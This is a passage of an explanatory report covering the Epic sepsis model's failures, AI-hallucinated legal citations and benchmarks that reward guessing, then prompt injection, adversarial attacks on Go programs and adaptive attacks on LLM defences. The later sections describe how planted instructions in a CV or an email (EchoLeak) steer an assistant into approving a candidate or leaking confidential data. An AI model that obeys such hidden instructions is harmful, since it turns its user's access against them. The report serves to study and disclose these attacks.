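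Staff had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843 patients whom the model caught. That is one patient without timely treatment for every 38 alerts. An Epic spokesperson quoted by TechTarget defended the model by saying that it would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Getting help to those patients sooner would be a real benefit, but staff would have had to look into 6,971 alerts to deliver it, and people who receive mostly false alarms tend to start ignoring them.

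Epic also objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not fine-tuned the model first. In Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company recommended a higher threshold for doctors and nurses. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. A higher threshold would have cut false alarms but missed more than 1,709 cases, and it could not have changed the AUC. The objection about fine-tuning was stronger, as Epic's next version would show.

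### Why the developer's figures were higher

Singh, one of the validation's authors, traced the gap to how Epic had defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh did not accuse Epic of a faulty analysis, but Epic had trained its model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, and clinicians miss some cases.

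Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They evaluated the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, each time using only the scores from before a certain moment.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
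| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as signs that staff suspected sepsis. Lactate is a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff gave one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria. Before that first order, when a warning would have been most useful, the model did no better than chance.

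The model's inputs included antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment, a problem called label leakage. Part of the drop also occurs because the record contains less information early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. Early prediction is therefore hard for any model, and Epic's also relied on the judgement of the people it was supposed to alert.

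### How hospital data shift

Distribution shift can come from a difference in patients. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes models that worked when researchers moved them from academic hospitals to community hospitals, but not in the other direction. Academic hospitals treat more complicated cases, so their data probably covers most of the cases at a community hospital, while the reverse is less likely.

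The same patient can also produce different data in different hospitals. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) lists examples that have little to do with patients' health. A hospital may adopt a new edition of the diagnostic codes, or a routine software update may change what a field in the record means. When payers reimbursed sepsis differently from other causes of death, documented diagnoses of sepsis rose. One model for detecting hip fractures relied on which scanner and technician had produced the X-ray.

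Inputs that reflect clinicians' suspicions are fragile for the same reason. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* describes a model that learns to treat a lactate order as a sign of sepsis. If the hospital then decides to test lactate more often, an order is no longer as reliable a sign of sepsis, and the model gets worse even though the patients are the same. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a theoretical problem in which a model rates a patient as low risk because nobody has ordered tests, and the low score then persuades the doctor not to order any.

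Medicine changes over the years, even in one place. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008 to 2010. Ward staff would not easily notice such a small, slow decline.

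### The alarm during Covid-19

A much faster shift came in 2020. In April, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. A regulator Macrae interviewed had asked how anyone would notice that a model had begun to decay. At Michigan, people noticed because nurses complained, and a committee had the authority to turn the alarm off.

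Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired that committee, explain that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Before 2020, an inpatient with a fever who was getting worse often had a bacterial infection. By April 2020, many such patients had a virus instead.

The explanation is plausible, but the available numbers do not prove it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first Covid-19 case in four health systems. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while alerts rose by 43%, from 953 a day to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which alone would raise the share. It would not raise the total number of alerts, so that increase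 must have come from new patients or from changes in those already there.

The researchers did not check whether the extra alerts were right. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with Covid-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many alerts may have been for patients in real danger. Kamran and colleagues cite work in which the model ranked patients about equally well with and without Covid-19, despite a large difference in alerts. If a model's scores all drift upwards, its AUC can stay the same while a fixed threshold of 6 produces far more alerts. If that happened here, the failure was in calibration, and the hospital could have raised the threshold. Turning the alarm off was still reasonable in April 2020, because nobody had time to find out and a response designed for bacterial sepsis might not have suited patients with a virus.

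Michigan later resumed using the model. It was one of four health systems in a 2026 study, all of which used the first version for live alerts until they installed the second. Michigan switched in late 2024, after its own researchers had twice published evidence that the first version worked poorly there.

### Did the model fail, or the records?

Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, argues that public debate confuses systems that reason badly with systems that reason properly from bad information. He puts the sepsis model in the second group. He writes that Michigan's records were incomplete and inconsistently coded, with test results and vital signs entered late or in fields the model could not read, and that a clinician using the same records would have been misled in the same way.

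The distinction is useful because better data entry can fix bad records, but a bad model has to be replaced. But the studies of Epic's model do not fit his diagnosis well. Singh blamed the billing codes and the timing of onset, both of which Epic chose during development. Perfect record-keeping at Michigan would not have changed either of them, or stopped the model from using antibiotics as a clue.

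Clinicians at Michigan usually acted before their patients met the criteria for sepsis. This also counts against Santoro, but only weakly, because the clinicians could see and talk to the patients as well as read the records. A better test is to give two models the same records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* by running both versions of Epic's model on the same patients at Michigan and three other health systems. The new version did better at every site, at every threshold and on every measure. If the records had been the main obstacle, a new model could not have done so much better with them.

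Santoro is right that local recording habits mattered. Epic had tuned the new version on each site's own past records, so part of its advantage may come from having learned those habits. But the records were good enough for a model tuned on them, and it is easier to adapt a model to a hospital than to make every hospital record things as Epic's three original sites did.

### The revised model

Epic released the second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. In tests on 227,091 encounters at the four health systems, its AUC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory in Georgia and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. The first version's AUCs on the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

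The results also varied between sites. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan would have had to set the threshold at 14 and Emory at 37. The model did best at the two sites where most sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and worst at the two large referral centres, where patients are sicker and more often develop sepsis during their stay.

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's software in the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in the north-eastern United States. They ran it on 198,494 encounters in 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. The AUC was 0.89 under the definition of sepsis used to train the software, and 0.94 and 0.85 under two other official definitions, for the same scores and patients. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. Differing definitions also explain part of the earlier dispute over the first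 version, since another hospital had found an AUC of 0.83 for it by counting cases from diagnostic codes.

At a threshold of 9, the second version caught 82% of sepsis cases at Mass General Brigham, typically 3.4 hours before onset. It flagged 21% of encounters, and 11% of those flagged had sepsis. The old version at Michigan flagged 18% of stays, 12% of them correctly, but caught only a third of the cases. The comparison is rough because the patients and definitions differ, but it suggests that the new version misses far fewer cases, while staff still check eight or nine patients for each real one.

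Label leakage also seems to have shrunk. Dutta and colleagues repeated Kamran's test and reported no significant loss of performance before treatment began. However, the AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75, still much better than 0.47, when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because those scores are unreliable. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the researchers left them out, and the AUC does not reflect this weakness. If the alarm caught 60% of the rest, it caught about 42% of all sepsis patients there.

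Hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, used it and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether patients lived longer. An earlier study of the first version reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital switched on the alerts, but it compared the periods before and after the change and identified patients from billing codes. Staff who had become more aware of sepsis may have diagnosed more mild cases, which would have lowered the death rate even if the alerts saved no one.

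### Devices that regulators do check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices, including many that use AI. Hospitals received Epic's model as part of their records software, without FDA authorisation. But authorisation does not always require evidence from patients. Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined 521 authorised AI devices for a 2024 article in *Nature Medicine* and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them, or 43%.

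Branden Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of the 950 AI devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 had been the subject of 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The 6% of devices recalled may understate how many have faults, because a company can recall a device only after someone notices a problem. At Michigan, it took a research team with access to nearly 40,000 hospital stays to notice the sepsis alarm's faults. The early recalls suggest that more testing before authorisation would have caught some of the faults behind them.

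### What local testing catches and misses

Testing a model on a hospital's own patients without showing staff its alerts, as Mass General Brigham did, would have exposed most of the first version's problems. Such a test shows how many alerts staff would get, how many cases the model misses and which alert threshold suits the hospital. If the testers also discard scores from after the first treatment order, it shows whether the model provides information clinicians don't already have.

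Small hospitals will struggle to do this. Mass General Brigham's two smallest hospitals had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. If a model caught 60% of those cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. Narrowing that range to five points either way would take about 370 cases, or roughly 20 months at the same rate, and by then the software or the patients may have changed.

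A flawed definition of sepsis distorts the results of even a large test. The 2026 four-system study counted a patient as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If a patient had sepsis and nobody treated it, the study recorded no sepsis and counted an alert for that patient as a false alarm, even though the alarm would be most useful for these patients.

The problem gets worse once the alerts are live. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient qualify as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. The researchers were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates stayed level after the new version arrived. Their hospitals had already been using the old alerts, so the change in behaviour was probably small, but a hospital installing its first sepsis alarm would not have that reassurance.

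Monitoring after installation has to separate the changes that matter from the many that don't. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* describes software that watches hospital data for shifts. The software detected shifts when the number of certain blood tests changed, but not when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for heart damage, which an engineer might have expected to cause trouble. Finlayson and colleagues recommend combining this kind of monitoring with an easy way for clinicians to report odd behaviour. Clinicians are good at noticing a flood of alerts but much less likely to notice that an alarm has gone quiet, because a patient the model misses looks the same on the screen as a patient who is well.

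## Invented case law in court filings

In 2023, two New York lawyers suing the airline Avianca over a client's injury needed earlier court decisions to persuade the judge not to dismiss the claim. Their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases, so they asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Their brief cited at least six decisions that no court had issued, with invented quotations. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

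In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. Charlotin notes in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of such decisions, that Castel punished them less for the first mistake than for standing by it.

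### What the count can show

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a database of cases in which a court has found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. It also includes a few cases where nobody confirmed the use of AI. NPR (2025) reported 206 cases that July, and Ochsner, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, reported 712 in December. The total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by late November, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

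The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models, but late entries may explain much of the drop. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, courts had decided roughly 1,630 of the listed cases by 17 May. The database held only 1,455 that day, so Charlotin must have added about 175 afterwards. A backlog of the same size in November would account for most of the apparent fall.

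People without a lawyer account for 60% of the US cases involving such documents, according to an analysis by the company LawDistrict cited in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*. Of the 3,609 errors the analysis reviewed, 53% were invented cases, 26% were real cases wrongly described and 20% were false quotations. Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge's order that a clerk drafted with AI. The order cited an appeal decision and quoted legislation, neither of which existed. In October 2026 an appeals court moved the lawsuit to another judge.

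Penalties vary widely. In July 2025 a federal judge fined two lawyers for MyPillow founder Mike Lindell. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. In April 2026, Scientific American reported, Alabama's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised not to cite invented cases again and then cited more at the end of the next sentence. By the time of LawDistrict's analysis, recorded fines in the United States had passed $1.15 million.

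The database is good evidence that the problem exists in dozens of countries, and of what happens to people whom courts catch. It can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI. The 574 US cases from the first half of 2026 would be 0.06% of a million such filings but nearly 6% of ten thousand. The database also can't show whether people without lawyers are more careless, since they may use chatbots more often or judges may spot their mistakes more easily. AI use is rising. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the fall in cases is real, the rate per AI-drafted filing has probably fallen faster than the number of cases.

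For scientific papers, researchers can calculate a rate of invented references because they can check every reference in an archive. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his team checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers. The rate of invented references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first weeks of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

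Even when the total number of references is known, estimates of how many are invented depend on the method. Topaz's team found 4,046 invented references over about three years, while Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated 146,932 for 2025 alone in a similar number of references. Yin's audit also covered preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, but a gap that large suggests that the two teams also counted differently. Both teams found a steep rise in invented references.

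### Why a language model invents facts

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text which strings of words are likely. In post-training, developers adjust it to be useful and truthful. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces falsehoods even if the text contains none, and that post-training fails to remove them.

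Their argument about pretraining links writing to sorting. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors. A language model can sort the pile: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and an error otherwise. A model that rarely produced errors would give them low probabilities, so it would sort well. It follows that where sorting is hard, the model must also produce errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

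error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − (valid answers ÷ possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the threshold, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. The middle term is also small when there are many wrong answers for each right one, as with a person's birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If a model has learned nothing about the date, its error rate in sorting right dates from wrong ones is near one half, so the lower bound on its error rate in writing is close to 100%.

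A language model can learn spelling from patterns in its training text, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday that way. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If a birdwatcher has recorded a hundred birds, and twenty are the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

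Case citations fit this account well because nothing about a dispute determines the volume and page where the court's decision appears. Famous decisions recur throughout legal writing, but a minor ruling on an airline passenger's injury may appear once or never. The model's training data contains many citations, so it can produce one that is correctly formatted but has the wrong details.

Models also produce falsehoods for other reasons. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The question contains the information needed, but the model receives text in chunks of several letters. A later DeepSeek model that spells the word out before answering counts correctly.

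Kalai and colleagues reject some critics' conclusion that hallucination is inevitable, because the bound applies to calibrated models straight out of pretraining. A program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. Post-training could move models some way towards that behaviour, so the harder question is why it has not moved them further.

### Tests that reward guessing

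Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one model declines to answer, while the other guesses and gives 4 correct answers and 36 false ones. The model that guesses scores 64 and the model that declines scores 60, so a developer who trains for the higher score will end up with a model that guesses.

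Some school exams solve this by deducting marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose that each benchmark question should state a confidence target, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.)

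| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Answering always beats declining when wrong answers carry no penalty, but a model that is 60% sure should decline if each wrong answer loses 3 points. With that penalty, the cautious model in the invented example would still score 60, while the guesser would score 64 − 36 × 3 = −44.

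Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and the explanation is convenient for companies that make models because it attributes the problem to shared tests, although each company decides what to reward in its own training. The authors could reply that a company that trains for caution looks worse in the public comparisons that customers read. Both points can be true, and the proposal makes sense either way.

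Stating the target may not be enough. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The penalty for wrong answers also works only if a model's confidence is calibrated. A model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time will keep answering and losing points. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training.

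Researchers have since tried to train the behaviour directly. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that teaches one model to follow whatever confidence target the user sets, whereas earlier methods built in a single fixed penalty. Its tests suggest that the model keeps most of its general ability. Benchmarks have changed more slowly. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a factual knowledge test that penalises wrong answers more than declining to answer, but *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found that the newer three-outcome training methods still relied on right-or-wrong evaluation.

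### Research tools that look up the law

Legal publishers offered a different remedy, retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database of real documents and passes the results to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. LexisNexis, one of the two dominant legal publishers in the United States, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that product and two from its rival Thomson Reuters. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the tests, so they could not later pick questions to make the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular court's territory or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts and 22 contained a false premise. Between March and May 2024 the researchers typed the questions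 into each tool and graded the answers by hand. Another grader re-marked 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85%.

They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. The last column below is calculated from the others and excludes incomplete answers.

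| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated as often as Lexis+ AI, but only because it left most questions without a complete answer. Nearly half of the complete answers it did give were wrong. An error rate is therefore of little use without the abstention rate.

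All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 working without a database, but the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless necessary, which encourages guessing. The tools' errors were harder to spot than those in *Mata*. One Westlaw answer described Nebraska's highest court reversing the US Supreme Court on federal law, which it cannot do. A Lexis+ AI answer credited a real case to Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed. LexisNexis could still call its citations hallucination-free in a narrow sense, because the links led to real documents.

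These rates describe products from the spring of 2024. LexisNexis had released a new version by the time the researchers published.

### Whether newer models err less

Newer models invent far fewer references. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* summarises an analysis reported by *Nature* in November 2026. Researchers collected 50 strange language model behaviours described in papers since 2022 and ran the original prompts on 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never cited nonexistent academic sources, and nearly half of the 50 behaviours had mostly disappeared.

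The analysis is not peer-reviewed, and its reuse of published prompts is a weakness because developers may have trained their models on them. Topaz also pointed out that invented references in papers have kept rising, probably because more people use language models and many use older ones. Papers also take months to appear, so the archives reflect older models.

Inventing a reference is only one kind of error. Testing whether newer models are more truthful in general requires counting right answers, wrong answers and declined questions separately. *Know2Guess* (2026) makes this possible for some small models that anyone can download. Its benchmark has questions that a model is expected to answer and others that it should decline. The share of wrong answers in the table is calculated from the published scores.

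| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Declined when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 34% | 30% | 36% | 100% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B (2025) | 44% | 52% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | 48% | 46% | 6% | 92% |

The first three columns cover questions that the model should answer. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B are the fairest pair to compare because both come from Alibaba and are similar in size. Qwen3.5-9B, the newer model, gives more right answers and more wrong ones because it declines far less often. When it answers, it is right about 51% of the time, against about 54% for the older model.

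The newer model still has the higher overall score on the benchmark, 0.57 to 0.47. The score counts right answers and justified refusals, so on a question that has an answer, a wrong reply scores no worse than "I don't know". This creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticised, even though the benchmark was built to detect guessing. If each wrong answer carried a penalty of 3, both models would score far below zero on these questions, and the newer one would do worse.

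Models have become less likely to answer every question, however. Llama-3-8B, from 2024, declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined, while all three models in the table declined more than 90%. This is good evidence that post-training can teach models to decline questions that have no good answer. It seems harder to teach them to decline when an answer exists but they lack the information to give it.

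One small pair is not enough to show what happens in the largest commercial models, which know more and can often search the web. The evidence suggests that these models invent fewer references. But Kalai and colleagues note that searching does not remove the incentive to guess, because a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

### Whether people still check

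A lawyer who reads every cited case will catch an invented one, whatever the model's error rate, but lawyers may stop reading the cases as errors become rare. If verifying a citation takes ten minutes and one citation in five is false, a lawyer finds a false one for every 50 minutes of checking, on average. If one in a thousand is false, finding one takes about 167 hours. Few clients would pay for that much checking, and few lawyers would stay attentive throughout.

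Topaz, who has studied AI for 15 years, told CBS News in *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* that an AI app he used to polish a paper inserted a fake citation. The citation passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it. Invented references are still very rare in biomedical papers, but publishers had done nothing about 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of his audit.

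Ignorance, haste and indifference explain the court cases better than trust earned by a reliable machine. The lawyers in *Mata* were using a new tool that often made things up, and they had not had years of good answers from it. Some people don't check even after a warning. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York foreclosure appeal in which the opening brief cited six non-existent cases. After the other side pointed this out, the defendant's later papers added more, bringing the total to 23. The evidence lacks an experiment that varies the error rate and measures how carefully people check.

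Even if people check less carefully, they cannot miss more than 100% of errors. If they now miss 30% of false citations, a tenfold fall in the error rate would reduce the harm per filing even if they stopped checking.

Software can also do the most tedious part of the checking. The Free Law Project, the non-profit that employs Hicks, offers free tools that compare AI's legal work with real court records. A lookup takes seconds, so it is worth doing even if errors are rare.

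Looking up a case shows only that it exists. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a real case cited for something it does not hold will pass a database search and may survive a quick skim. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations and false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Software can search an opinion for a quotation, but someone has to read it to learn what the court decided.

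## AI assistants that obey instructions hidden in what they read

An AI assistant that handles its user's email also reads messages from strangers, some of whom may write them to take control of the assistant. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. The chatbots that invented case law, by contrast, failed without anyone trying to cause it.

The attack works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the assistant fetches as one stream of text, and predicts what should come next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). A recruiter's system asks a model to score applicants' CVs, and one applicant hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The developer meant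 the CV as data, but the model may treat that line as an instruction.

Websites had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which a visitor types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Developers solved it by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation. Developers can mark outside text as untrusted, or train a model to give its developer's instructions priority, but these measures only make the model less likely to obey instructions hidden in that text.

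Prompt injection lets an outsider use whatever access the user has given the assistant. Assistants can also do damage when nobody attacks them, and some have attacked others.

### The EchoLeak flaw

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email and their company's documents. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through Copilot by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak.

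*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal files and follow the instructions. It then put confidential details into its answer in a form that made the employee's software send them to the attacker. The employee did not have to click anything and would have noticed at most a broken image.

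The attack put at risk every email and file that the employee could open, since Copilot could read them too. The attacker needed no account at the company. The researchers found a way around all three of Microsoft's defences: a detector for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a restriction on which websites Copilot's display could contact.

Aim Security reported the flaw privately. Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished them on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies published the details on 11 June. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and its score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft found no sign that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

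Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection that could extract real data from a widely used product. As far as anyone knows, only researchers ever used it that way. The hazard was serious because the flaw stayed open for about four months after it was reported, and a victim would have had difficulty noticing a theft.

### A superhuman program that loses to a weak player

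Experiments with the board game Go suggest that greater skill alone is not enough to stop models from falling for such tricks. In Go, two players take turns placing stones, which they use to surround territory and to surround and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Before each move it searches ahead through possible positions, and it plays better the more it searches.

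Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones, and learned only from its own moves. It could check what KataGo's network would do in any position but could not see its weights.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games too soon. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers added a rule that blocked the trick, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained another attacker against the repaired program. This one lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured the ring.

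| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million, each move can take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Yet the attacker that beat it loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring trick from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

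KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring, so its confidence gave no useful warning.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two other defences on later versions of KataGo. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the weakness.

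The table gives the win rates of newly trained attackers. The figures in the last column are for a heavy search of 65,536 positions per move.

| Defence | Highest win rate | Win rate against heavy search |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 92% | 27% (December 2023 version), 56% (May 2024 version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 90% | 42% |
| Different type of network | 78% | 78% |

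The 27% comes from the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The attacker that won 92% of games was trained with only 8% as much computing as the defence. Another, trained with 6%, used an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

The defences did help. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker, and one new attacker that won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move won only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so more efficient ways to generate attacks might one day make a full defence possible.

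They chose Go because robustness should have been easy to achieve there. KataGo is far better than humans, its opponent has few legal moves, and it trains against an opponent from the start. A language model has none of these advantages. However, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, which limits the comparison. The experiments show that robustness does not come automatically with skill, but not how robust a language model could become through deliberate work.

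### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Many researchers test a defence for language models by running a published collection of old attacks against it and counting how many succeed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading this can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined twelve defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

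Some of the twelve defences guard against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its developer's rules, and the others guard against prompt injection. The researchers chose an attack method to suit each defence. An automated attacker repeatedly proposes a text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to improve the text. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

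| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Careful wording | Marks trusted text, or repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
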